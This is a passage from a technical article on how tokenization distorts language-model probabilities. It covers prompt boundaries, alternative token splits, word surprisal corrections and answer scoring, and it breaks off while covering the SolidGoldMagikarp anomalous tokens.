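4. Add each listed token to that encoding, and discard the result if it is not canonical.
5. Multiply the model's token probabilities to get the probability of each remaining sequence.
6. Make the ending one character longer and repeat from step 2 until it includes the whole text.
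7. Add up the probabilities.

Suppose someone has typed "slo" as a prompt for a model with the small vocabulary from the first section, which includes "lo", "low" and "er" as well as single letters.

| Ending | Text before it, encoded | Tokens that start with the ending | Sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | s · l | o | None, because "l" and "o" merge |
| lo | s | lo, low | s · lo and s · low |
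| slo | Nothing | None | None |

Two sequences remain. The next character is "w" only in $\text{s} \cdot \text{low}$, because the tokenizer would have merged "lo" with a following "w". The probability of "w" is therefore $p(\text{s} \cdot \text{low})$ divided by the sum of the two sequences' probabilities. A model given the tokens "s" and "lo" would assign "w" a probability near zero.

To get the probabilities of all next characters, the algorithm groups the sequences by the character that follows the typed text. For a sequence that stops at the end of the text, such as s · lo, it uses the model's probabilities for the next token and groups those tokens by their first character. It can then update the covering after each new character, so it has to run the full search only once.

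Hayase and colleagues make this faster with a program called ByteSampler. With BPE, later text can change the tokenization only within a limited distance, so most of the prompt has just one possible encoding. ByteSampler stores that part once and keeps a small tree of alternatives for the last few characters. It tests whether a sequence is canonical by checking each pair of neighbouring tokens, which is enough for BPE but not for some other tokenizers. It then samples one branch according to the branches' probabilities, and the model continues token by token from there, so the extra computation happens only once.

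### Measured error and cost

Vieira and colleagues avoid the full covering by keeping only the most probable groups of sequences. They measured the error as the distance between the resulting next-byte probabilities and those from a run with 128 groups. With Llama-3.1-8B, two groups gave an error of 0.00016 at 36 bytes per second, and eight groups gave 0.00004 at 27 bytes per second. The 128-group run, at 3 bytes per second, was also an approximation, so the true error could be somewhat larger.

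Hayase and colleagues counted how many tokens the model had to process with the other exact methods for a random string of 100 characters. Ordinary encoding needed 23.5 tokens on average. The algorithm by Phan and colleagues needed 73.0, or 25.6 if the program reused earlier results, and ByteSampler needed 24.2. The complete covering would have needed about 2 × 10³⁰.

They also tested predicting just the next character, using 100,000 texts per language, each cut at a random point. They used OLMo2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for Chinese. "Extra tokens" is the average number of additional tokens the model had to process.

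| Method | English accuracy | Extra tokens | Chinese accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Token healing | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| Remove two tokens | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| Remove four tokens | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Removing four tokens gave slightly worse results than removing two. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model often writes the removed text back in an unusual split, which harms its next prediction. The exact method was the most accurate in both languages, and in Chinese it also needed the least computation of the remedies. In the repetition test by Xu and colleagues, ByteSampler reached 100% in Chinese, German and code, with about one extra run of the model per prompt.

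The exact approach also helps with code completion. Phan and colleagues report an 18% improvement on a test in which CodeLlama-7b fills gaps in Python code. But their method generates text byte by byte, which takes more steps than generating whole tokens, and their implementation uses a lot of memory.

The last two methods are exact only in a limited sense, because both ignore any probability the model gives to non-canonical token sequences. That probability is usually small, but Vieira and colleagues found that including it noticeably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average loss, from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte. They tested only 4,000 bytes, so the result is weak evidence about other text.

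### How the fault appears in a trace

The prompt-boundary problem usually appears in a log-probability trace as a sudden drop around the point where the prompt ends. The drop for "natural language processing" can be calculated from figures given by Xu and colleagues. When "processing" is one token, its probability is 0.788, a log-probability of −0.2. If the prompt stops before the "g", "process" and "in" together have a log-probability of −11.2, and the "g" has a log-probability of −6.2. The word looks very unlikely in the trace, although it is the model's most likely next word.

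The larger drop comes before the junction, in text the user typed. The model gave a high probability to "processing" as one token, so it gave little to a sequence that begins with "process" and "in". Someone who checks only the first generated token will miss this part of the distortion.

When the model writes the continuation itself, every token may have a normal probability, and the problem shows up as odd text. Xu and colleagues often saw an extra space, a missing character, or a different word with the same meaning. Other traces at the last prompt position can also mislead. For example, an attribution score for the predicted token is computed for a prediction that the cut has already distorted.

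Moving the end of the prompt back to an earlier safe point and rerunning the model tests whether the boundary is responsible. If the expected text becomes likely, the cut caused the low probability. If it stays unlikely, the model probably gives that text a low probability regardless of the cut. An odd continuation alone is weaker evidence of a boundary problem, because a chat model may also be reacting to a prompt that looks unfinished.

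## The same text split in different ways

The prompt-boundary problem shows that a model's predictions can depend on how the text is split as well as on the text itself. An observer can test for this anywhere in a prompt by giving the model different tokens that spell the same text and checking whether its behaviour changes. The observer has to supply token IDs rather than text, because a tokenizer would split the text in the canonical way, so the test is mostly limited to open models.

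### Counting and sampling splits

A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps, and a split either cuts or does not cut at each one. If every substring is in the vocabulary, the string has $2^{n-1}$ splits, or 512 for a ten-letter word. Real vocabularies lack many substrings, so the true number is lower, but still huge for longer texts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more than $10^{267}$ ways to split the abstract of their paper *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* with Llama 2's vocabulary.

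A program can count the splits without listing them. Let $W(i)$ be the number of ways to split the rest of the text from position $i$ onwards, with $W(n) = 1$ at the end. Then

$$W(i) = \sum_{j} W(j)$$

where the sum runs over every position $j$ such that the text between $i$ and $j$ is a vocabulary entry. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use the example of "cab" with the vocabulary "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". After "ca" there is one way to finish, and after "c" there are two (a · b and ab). From the start, the first token can be "c" with two ways to finish, "ca" with one, or "cab" with one, which makes four splits.

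The program can use the same counts to sample every split with equal probability. At position $i$, it picks the token that ends at $j$ with probability $W(j)/W(i)$. For "cab", it starts with "c" half the time and with "ca" or "cab" a quarter of the time each, so each of the four splits has a probability of one quarter. If it gave the three possible first tokens equal chances, it would pick "cab" a third of the time but c · ab only a sixth of the time.

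Zheng and colleagues apply this procedure inside each canonical token, so their random splits keep the canonical boundaries and add new ones. Ghosh and Jyothi sample from all splits of the whole string, which can also move a boundary. Both methods favour small pieces, because most splits have many cuts. If every substring were in the vocabulary, a random split of a ten-letter word would have 5.5 tokens on average. BPE dropout gives more control because it skips each merge with a chosen probability. The split stays close to the canonical one when that probability is low and approaches single characters when it is high.

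### Robustness and gains in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts either randomly or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its score with canonical tokenization that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
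| OLMo2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted figures of 93.4% and 90.8% thus belong to the most robust of the three models. When its input was split into single characters, even this model fell from 72.4% to 45.8% on Winograd, a set of two-choice questions about pronouns where guessing would give 50%, though it lost none of its score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

Guessing also inflates the averages. On easy science questions with four options, where random guessing would get 25% right, OLMo2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. It kept 43% of its original score, but only about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

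All three models did better on short written answers than on multiple choice. They answered in canonical tokens even when the prompt was split unusually, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that a longer answer helps because the model can then draw on its own normally split text.

On some tasks a different split improves the result. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks in which spelling or digit grouping might matter and tried them with Llama-3.1-8B:

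| Task | New split | Canonical accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a string | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell an acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

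Like o200k, Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so the new split turns 100 · 000 · 0 into 1 · 000 · 000.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, do much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo2 and Llama-3.1 everyday requests split into single characters. At best, 32% of the words in the replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a host who wanted a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear", then discussed having guests, so the model had picked up some of the request.

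Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on several versions of the same data. When the data used the ordinary chat template, 79% of the words in the model's replies were common English words. A plain "Question" and "Answer" template also worked. With no template between instruction and response, the share fell to 7%. When they kept the template but filled both turns with consecutive parts of a single response, the share was 18%. The improvement seems to depend on both a marked boundary between the turns and a second turn that answers the first instead of continuing it.

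Zheng and colleagues propose that both kinds of model recognise the words but treat them as misspelt, and that a base model then continues with more misspellings, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently to any request. In support, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words given as single characters. The base version got 90.8% right and the tuned version 92.0%. They then showed each version a misspelt word in canonical tokens next to the correct word in single characters, and asked which was misspelt. The base version scored 48.2% and the tuned version 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This fits their explanation, but a model that detected no misspelling in either word would also score 50%.

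A base model that writes nonsense after an unusual split may still have recognised the words. A task such as repeating a word tests this more directly than free writing does.

### Robustness in other languages

In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the English results hold in other languages, using three instruction-tuned models, six tasks and 27 languages. They re-split the whole question, including any answer choices, but left the system prompt and special tokens unchanged. They averaged the results for random splits over five samples. Losses in the table are relative to the canonical score.

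| Model | Average canonical score | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, these losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the tasks and the sampling methods differ.

Results for one model, language or task don't transfer well to another. On school mathematics problems, random splits lowered Qwen3's score by 19.9% and Gemma's by only 7.9%. As the pieces got smaller, scores in French and Portuguese fell little in Qwen3 but substantially in Llama. On average, scores fell more on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, the reverse of the English finding. Larger models did somewhat better. On a reading task, the score fell by 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and by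 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version.

Random splits also make the input longer, which could itself hurt performance. As a control, Ghosh and Jyothi used splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one on a set of science questions. Accuracy still fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points over 24 languages, with a 7.8-point drop in Hungarian and almost none in English or Chinese. Moving boundaries therefore does some damage even with little added length. But the loss is less than half that of any of the three models on these questions with unrestricted random splits. Splits of nearly canonical length may also leave more of the tokens unchanged, so the control can't show how much of the extra loss from unrestricted splits comes from length.

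Training Qwen3 on several splits of the same English questions raised its accuracy across the languages. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss from random tokens stayed at about 8.6%, so the model got better at the task without becoming much less dependent on the split.

### Adding up the probability of all splits

The existence of many splits also complicates the probability of a text. A model could write the same text through any of its splits, so the total probability that it writes text $x$ is

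$$P(x) = \sum_{v:\,\kappa(v) = x} p(v)$$

where $v$ is a token sequence and $\kappa$ decodes it. This sum is the marginal probability. Most evaluations use only the canonical term. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for the whole sum, because the canonical term alone also reflects how well the tokenizer suits the text.

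The sum is hard to compute. Counting splits was easy because the number of ways to finish depends only on the position in the text. The probability of the next token depends on all the earlier tokens, so two splits that reach the same position need separate calculations. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding the most probable split is NP-hard.

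Researchers therefore estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw $K$ splits from a distribution $q$ whose probabilities they can calculate, and average the ratios:

$$P(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(v_k)}{q(v_k)}$$

Suppose a text has two splits with probabilities 0.30 and 0.01, and $q$ picks them 90% and 10% of the time. The ratio is 0.333 for the first split and 0.1 for the second, so on average it equals the correct total of 0.31.

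The estimate is most reliable when $q$ resembles the model's own preferences. Cao and Rimell took $q$ from a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to splits, which BPE does not do. Chirkova and colleagues found a method that works with any tokenizer. For each word in turn, they list up to 128 splits, score them with the model, and draw one with probability proportional to its score.

The omitted probability was usually small. In Cao and Rimell's tests of models trained on news, summing over splits lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by at most 1.9%. That largest drop was on English abstracts of scientific papers and equals about 0.4% of the log-probability. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model, and mostly found gaps below 0.5% of the log-probability. The gap was larger for GPT-2 on speech transcripts (2.0%) and tweets (1.6%),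 and for BLOOM on Basque (1.3%). These are all far below the reduction of about a fifth in the small Llama-3.1-8B test described in the previous section.

A gap that is a small percentage of the log-probability can still be a large share of the probability. For GPT-2, Chirkova and colleagues measured a gap of 0.003 bits per character in news and 0.031 in tweets. At these rates, the canonical split of a 100-character passage holds about 82% of the total probability in news but about 12% in tweets.

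Most of the omitted probability comes from a few words. In Wikipedia text, the method almost always chose the canonical split for 90% of the words. It chose another split more than half the time for 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". Geh and colleagues give an extreme example, the invented word "Hypnopaturist". The canonical split Hyp · nop · atu · rist has 0.04% of the word's total probability, while Hyp · no · patu · rist has 99.5%. A log-probability trace of the canonical tokens would make this word look about 2,500 times less likely than it is.

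Geh and colleagues also report that estimated sums raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 points for three models. The evidence is weak because the gains appeared at a number of samples tuned for accuracy, before the estimates had settled. The largest gain, from 16.6% to 22.3%, was on four-choice questions, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

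In their work on canonical encodings, Vieira and colleagues treat the non-canonical probability as an error and remove it rather than add it. If $Z$ is the total probability of all canonical sequences, the corrected model assigns zero probability to non-canonical sequences and divides the probability of each canonical one by $Z$. This raises the log-probability of every canonical text by the same amount, $-\log_2 Z$ bits.

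The gain was 1.9 bits per text for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, corresponding to $Z$ values of about 0.27 and 0.38. Most texts that these models would write from an empty prompt therefore contain a non-canonical stretch. Even a 0.1% chance of departing from the canonical split at each token leaves only a 37% chance that a text of 1,000 tokens is canonical throughout. Dong and Qin found far less drift in answers to mathematics problems. The type of text may partly explain the difference, because Geh and colleagues found that most non-canonical output was code or non-English text.

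The sum gives the probability that the unmodified model writes a text, while the corrected probability is for a model that can write only canonical tokens. For ordinary prose, the canonical probability is usually close enough to either. For tweets, rare words and invented names, anyone who wants the probability of the text itself should at least try a few other splits.

### What a stable or unstable result shows

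Re-splitting a text is a useful test only if the model can do the task properly with the usual splits. Qwen3-4B scored 28% higher with random splits on one multiple-choice task, but Ghosh and Jyothi call these scores arbitrary because the model had failed to follow the instructions for answering.

The new splits must also differ clearly from the canonical one. Qwen3 already splits Gujarati almost into characters, and a typical sentence has only about 13 possible splits. Splitting Gujarati science questions into single characters lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 54.3% to 52.8%. With Gemma, a typical sentence has about $10^{60}$ possible splits, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

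Repeated words should have the same split each time. In news text, Cao and Rimell measured an average loss of 4.2 for a word's first appearance, 2.6 for a repeat with the same split, and 16.7 for a repeat with a different split. Part of the increase may reflect how unusual the second split was, but a test that splits each occurrence separately may still hide repetition from the model. The last tokens of the prompt should also stay canonical, so that the prompt-boundary problem doesn't interfere.

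If the behaviour stays the same across many clearly different splits, the observer can attribute it to the text rather than to one particular set of tokens, at least for that model, language and task. This doesn't validate the values in a trace, because two runs can reach the same answer with very different values under their tokens. Only the activations can show whether the model rebuilt a split word.

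If the behaviour changes under a new split, it depends on the tokens, but the canonical result isn't necessarily the misleading one. The model was trained far more on canonical tokens, so the change may come from the unfamiliar split. Re-splitting an unrelated sentence in the same prompt by a similar amount helps separate these explanations. If the behaviour changes as much, the cause is probably unusual input in general. If only one word's split matters, there is good reason to examine that word's tokens, since one of them may be defective.

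An improvement under a different split is easier to interpret than a decline, because unfamiliar tokens would normally make a result worse. Llama's accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic nearly doubled when only the digit grouping changed, so many of its errors under the canonical tokenization came from the grouping and weren't proof that the model couldn't do the arithmetic.

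## Computing a word's probability from token probabilities

A log-probability trace has one value per token, but an observer usually wants to know how expected a whole word was. The common measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the text before it. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is in bits, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit. For a word of several tokens, most researchers multiply the token probabilities, which is the same as adding the token surprisals. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) calls this sum standard practice. Whether the sum is correct depends on how the tokenizer marks word boundaries.

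### Why the product can be wrong

Some tokenizers, such as the original version of BPE by Sennrich and colleagues, mark the end of each word. Their vocabularies can contain "mat" with an end mark, for the complete word, and "mat" without one, for use inside longer words. A word's last token therefore shows that the word is over. Pimentel and Meister (2024) prove in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that, for these tokenizers, the product of the token probabilities is the word's probability.

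GPT-style tokenizers mark the beginning of a word, rather than its end, with a leading space. The token " mat" can therefore be the whole word or the first piece of a longer one, and only the next token shows which. The product of the word's token probabilities leaves out the probability that the word ends there.

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates the error with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so the product for "matron" is the probability of "mat" times the probability of "ron" after it. This product can never exceed the probability of "mat", although "matron" fits the sentence much better. Part of the penalty for the odd word "mat" also falls on the next word. After "mat", GPT-2 gives "ron" a high probability, which leaves little for "in", so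 someone reading the trace would think "in" was the surprising word.

Multiplying token probabilities can give word probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to "mat" as the next token and a probability of 1 to "ron" as the token after it. The words "mat" and "matron" then both get a probability of 1, but only one of them can be the next word.

### The correction

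Pimentel and Meister start from the definition of a conditional probability. The chance that the next word is $w$ equals the probability of the context followed by the complete word $w$, divided by the probability of the context with its own last word complete. In a tokenizer that marks beginnings, a word is complete when the next token starts a new word or the text ends. Let $B(x)$ be the total probability, after text $x$, of all the tokens that start a new word, plus that of the end of the text. For a word with pieces $s_1, \dots, s_n$ after context $c$,

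$$P(w \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid c, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \times \frac{B(c\,w)}{B(c)}$$

Take the context "She saw the" and the word "mark", with illustrative figures. The token "mark" has a probability of 0.02. After it, a new word begins with probability 0.7, and the other 0.3 belongs to pieces such as "er" and "ing", which would make the word "marker" or "marking". After "the", a new word begins with probability 0.95. The corrected probability is

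$$0.02 \times \frac{0.7}{0.95} = 0.0147$$

The correction raises the surprisal of "mark" from 5.64 to 6.08 bits. It adds 0.51 bits for the boundary after the word and subtracts 0.07 bits for the boundary before it. The next word's surprisal falls by the same 0.51 bits, before the correction adds a term for that word's own ending. The correction thus moves surprisal between neighbouring words and barely changes the total for a passage. It lowers a word's surprisal if the boundary before the word was less likely than the one after it.

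Oh and Schuler arrived at the same correction independently. It needs no extra run of the model, because the model already computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at each position. An API that returns only the top few tokens doesn't provide the full sums, only bounds on them. If the listed tokens that start a new word add up to 0.6 and those that continue the current one add up to 0.25, $B$ lies between 0.6 and 0.75.

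The formula needs adjusting in some cases. The first word of a text usually has no leading space, so the denominator must add up the tokens without one. Tokens that begin with punctuation belong in $B$ if "mark," counts as the word "mark" plus a separate comma, but not if a word is whatever stands between spaces. The formula also assumes that no token crosses a word boundary, which fails for vocabularies with multi-word tokens. It uses only the canonical split, so it leaves out the usually small probability of the other splits.

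### What the correction changed

Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people look at each word, on the theory that unexpected words take more effort to process. They fit a statistical model with word length and frequency, add surprisal, and measure how much the fit improves. Pimentel and Meister ran this analysis on four English datasets with eleven models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. With the correction, surprisal's contribution to the fit grew by about 3% to 8% on the Provo dataset and by at most about 1.5% on the other three. For the smallest GPT-2, the contribution rose from 3.47 to 3.63 on Provo and from 5.24 to 5.25 on Brown. Few of these gains were statistically significant for a single model, but they were significant on every dataset when the researchers pooled the models.

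Their second analysis was about why some words are longer than others. One theory links a word's length to its frequency, and another to its surprisal in typical contexts. The correction weakened the correlation between length and surprisal. Frequency had already been the better predictor, so the conclusion stayed the same.

Oh and Schuler found a clearer effect in garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "Because the suspect changed the file deserved further investigation", readers first take "the file" as the object of "changed" and have to reinterpret the sentence at "deserved". A comma after "changed" prevents this. Without it, a model gives a high probability to a comma after "file", and therefore a low probability to any token that begins with a space. The plain product includes this low probability in the probability of "deserved", and the correction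 moves it to "file".

They used four sizes of GPT-2 to predict reading times for 24 such sentences with and without the comma. The correction significantly reduced the predicted slowdown at the two words after the critical word, except for GPT-2 Large at the second of these. The predicted slowdown didn't fall at the critical word itself, because the extra surprisal of the preceding word carried over. Earlier studies had found that surprisal predicts far less slowdown than people show, and the correction widens that gap.

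Oh and Schuler found that the correction made surprisal a worse predictor of reading times on two datasets of ordinary text, Natural Stories and Dundee, where Pimentel and Meister found small improvements. Predictions worsened most for Pythia models that had trained on only 256 to 1,000 batches of text. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two teams used different control variables. Reading times can't show which formula gives the model's probability for a word, because people may not read the way the model predicts, so only the probability argument supports the correction.

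### Which unit to score

In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) argue that the space after a word need not count towards its surprisal. Oh and Schuler had argued that in self-paced reading, where each key press reveals one word, readers can see that the current word is complete. Giulianelli and colleagues reply that readers know about the space before the word just as well. They note that eye-tracking studies traditionally assign the preceding space to a word, and they treat the choice between the two spaces as an empirical question.

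They propose converting the token probabilities into character probabilities, using the covering method from the section on prompt boundaries, and then scoring whatever stretch of characters suits the question. On one dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was about twice as good as the surprisal of the whole word at predicting whether readers would skip it. This makes sense because readers decide whether to skip a word before looking at it directly. The surprisal of a single token can't replace this measure, because many tokens can begin with the same three characters.

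Pimentel and Meister consider the two approaches complementary. A character model gives the probability of a stretch of characters. To get the probability of the word "compute" from it, one has to add up the probabilities of "compute" followed by each possible ending, such as a space, a comma or the end of the text. The plain product for "mat" is only the probability that the next token is "mat" with its leading space. That is too low for the stretch of characters, because it leaves out other tokens that begin the same way, such as "match", and it can be too high for the word, because it includes cases where "ron" follows to make "matron".

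Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, object to the correction because it sorts every token into those that start a word and those that continue one, regardless of context. A comma, for example, is part of a number in "1,000" but separates two clauses in "end, he said". The same word also becomes two different units depending on whether it starts the text or follows a space. They recommend choosing the units first and then converting the model to those units. A small rule-based program called a transducer reads the text and inserts separators, and an algorithm adds up the probabilities of all texts that produce the same units.

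They tested this with GPT-2 on the eye movements of 46 readers. Surprisal improved predictions of total reading time for tokens and for three definitions of a word, but not for single characters. The gains can't be used to rank the units, because each unit has different observations and control variables. Context-sensitive word rules also made the program slower. It scored 12 symbols per second with them, compared with about 200 when it split only at spaces.

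Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so $B$ has no obvious definition and researchers must choose the unit explicitly. Kiegeland and colleagues give the example 乒乓球拍卖完了, which can mean either that an auction of ping-pong balls is over or that the ping-pong paddles have sold out. The character 拍 begins a word in the first reading and ends one in the second. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, adds up the token surprisals within each word. This sum measures how expected those tokens were, but it has no term for the word ending there.

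### Scoring only the first piece of an answer

People make the same mistake when they measure how strongly a model favours an answer by looking up only the answer's first token. This is convenient because one run of the model scores every candidate. But if the answer is "Tangier" and its first token is "Tang", the score includes any probability the model gives to the Tang dynasty. Two candidates that begin with the same token get identical scores.

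Researchers often take the same shortcut with entropy, the average surprisal of the next word before it is seen, by computing it over first tokens only. If the first token is certain but four endings are equally likely, the first-token entropy is 0 bits and the word entropy is 2 bits. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, estimated GPT-2's word entropy by sampling 512 complete words at each position and averaging their surprisals. First-token entropy was consistently too low, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so multiplying by a constant would not correct it.

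The choice between first-token and word entropy also affected the results. On the Natural Stories reading times, first-token entropy improved the statistical model's log-likelihood by 29, while word entropy improved it by 72. In eye-tracking data the gains were tiny, and first-token entropy did slightly better on five of six measures. These experiments show that the first-token shortcut can mislead. They don't show how often it changes the ranking of answers to a question, because they concern uncertainty about the next word in running text.

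First-piece scoring is reasonable if the candidates start with different tokens and the model rarely continues any of those tokens into something other than the matching candidate. An observer can check the first condition by tokenizing the candidates, and the second by sampling continuations after each first token. If either condition fails, the observer should score the complete answers.

The product for "New York" includes every case in which the model would have gone on to write "New York City". Scoring "New York" as the whole answer therefore requires multiplying by the probability that the answer stops there, which is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that count as a stop, such as a full stop, a line break or the end-of-message marker. The denominator $B(c)$ is the same for all candidates that begin a new word in the same context, so it cancels in comparisons between them.

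### Comparing answers of different lengths

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so answers with more tokens tend to score lower. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power*, describe the extreme case of an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. A very small vocabulary can split "journey" into seven tokens and keep "to" as one. With 256 equally likely tokens, "journey" has a surprisal of 56 bits and "to" has 8 bits, whatever the context.

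Training removes much of this effect, because a model can learn that a word's later pieces are nearly certain given the first, and such tokens add almost no surprisal. Oh and Schuler trained models of three sizes with eleven vocabularies, from 256 to 128,000 entries. The choice of vocabulary affected the fit to reading times much less for the largest models than for the smallest. On average across the three model sizes, a vocabulary of about 8,000 entries predicted reading times best, far fewer than GPT-2's 50,257.

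A common remedy for length is to divide the total surprisal by the number of tokens, but this introduces a new dependence on the tokenizer. Suppose answer X is one token with a probability of 0.10, and answer Y has two pieces with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.98:

| Answer | Probability | Total surprisal | Surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Y | 0.049 | 4.35 bits | 2.18 bits |

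The model is about twice as likely to write X, but Y has the higher per-token average because its second token was easy to predict. If Y were a single token with the same probability of 0.049, it would score lower than X on both measures. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids this dependence on how the word is split, although it still favours long answers with predictable endings.

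The right score depends on what the observer wants to know. The total, once it includes the ending, correctly shows which answer the model is more likely to write, and a longer answer that scores lower really is less likely. To measure how much the question supports an answer, it makes more sense to compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt. If the neutral probabilities are 0.05 for X and 0.001 for Y, the question doubles X's probability and multiplies Y's by 49. When the ranking changes with the method, the observer should report the totals and token counts along with any adjusted score.

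## SolidGoldMagikarp and the first anomalous tokens

Some vocabulary entries are faulty wherever they appear, unlike the tokens discussed so far, which cause trouble only through how they divide a text. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a hundred of these faulty entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 shares with GPT-3. They announced the finding on the online forum LessWrong on 5 February, and *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) added technical details a day later. The title comes from the best-known of these tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space, which has the ID 43453.

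### How the tokens came to light

While looking for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embedding vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. Most groups contained words with related meanings. To label each group, they looked up the token closest to its centre. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they usually weren't members of the groups whose centres they were closest to.

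In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, the odd tokens lay near the centroid, the average of all 50,257 token vectors. A group's centre is the average of vectors that point in many directions, so it tends to be nearer the centroid than the group's members are. A token almost at the centroid can therefore be closer to the group's centre than any of the group's own words are.

A web search turned up little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter thread from 2 February, a user also reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute", while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". The user used such answers to identify related models.

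To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins prompted davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. It correctly repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and ended up with 374 tokens that neither model handled well. They classed 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens are mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

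### What the models wrote

The requests were simple, such as "Please can you repeat back the string" followed by the token in quotation marks. ChatGPT often stopped after the opening quotation mark or gave a different word. davinci-instruct-beta gave stranger answers. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it wrote "You're a jerk.", and for "SpaceEngineers" it spelled out "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D". Other replies were evasive, such as "You are not authorized to access this information." Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of many thousands of completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token from the word "newcomer", but they could not explain why.

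The answers also varied at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token and should give the same answer every time. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected rounding errors. If two continuations have almost the same probability, a tiny difference in the arithmetic decides which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. Users saw some variation with ordinary prompts too, so varying answers aren't a reliable sign of a defective token.

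By 14 February 2023, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, which could now repeat the strings. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers still failed.

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins instead showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then gave it one of 85 anomalous tokens to copy. For comparison, they also tested 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The table also gives distances from the centroid, using the anomalous token at the extreme of each model's list as the example.

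| Model | Example anomalous token | Average token | Anomalous tokens copied | Words copied | Nonsense copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 1.53 | 3.39 | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 3.34 | 1.84 | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The most informative comparison is with the nonsense strings, which the models copied about as well as words even though these strings had probably never appeared in the training data either. The tokenizer splits an unknown string into familiar pieces that the model can copy, but an anomalous token is a single unit with no such pieces.

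### Where the strings came from

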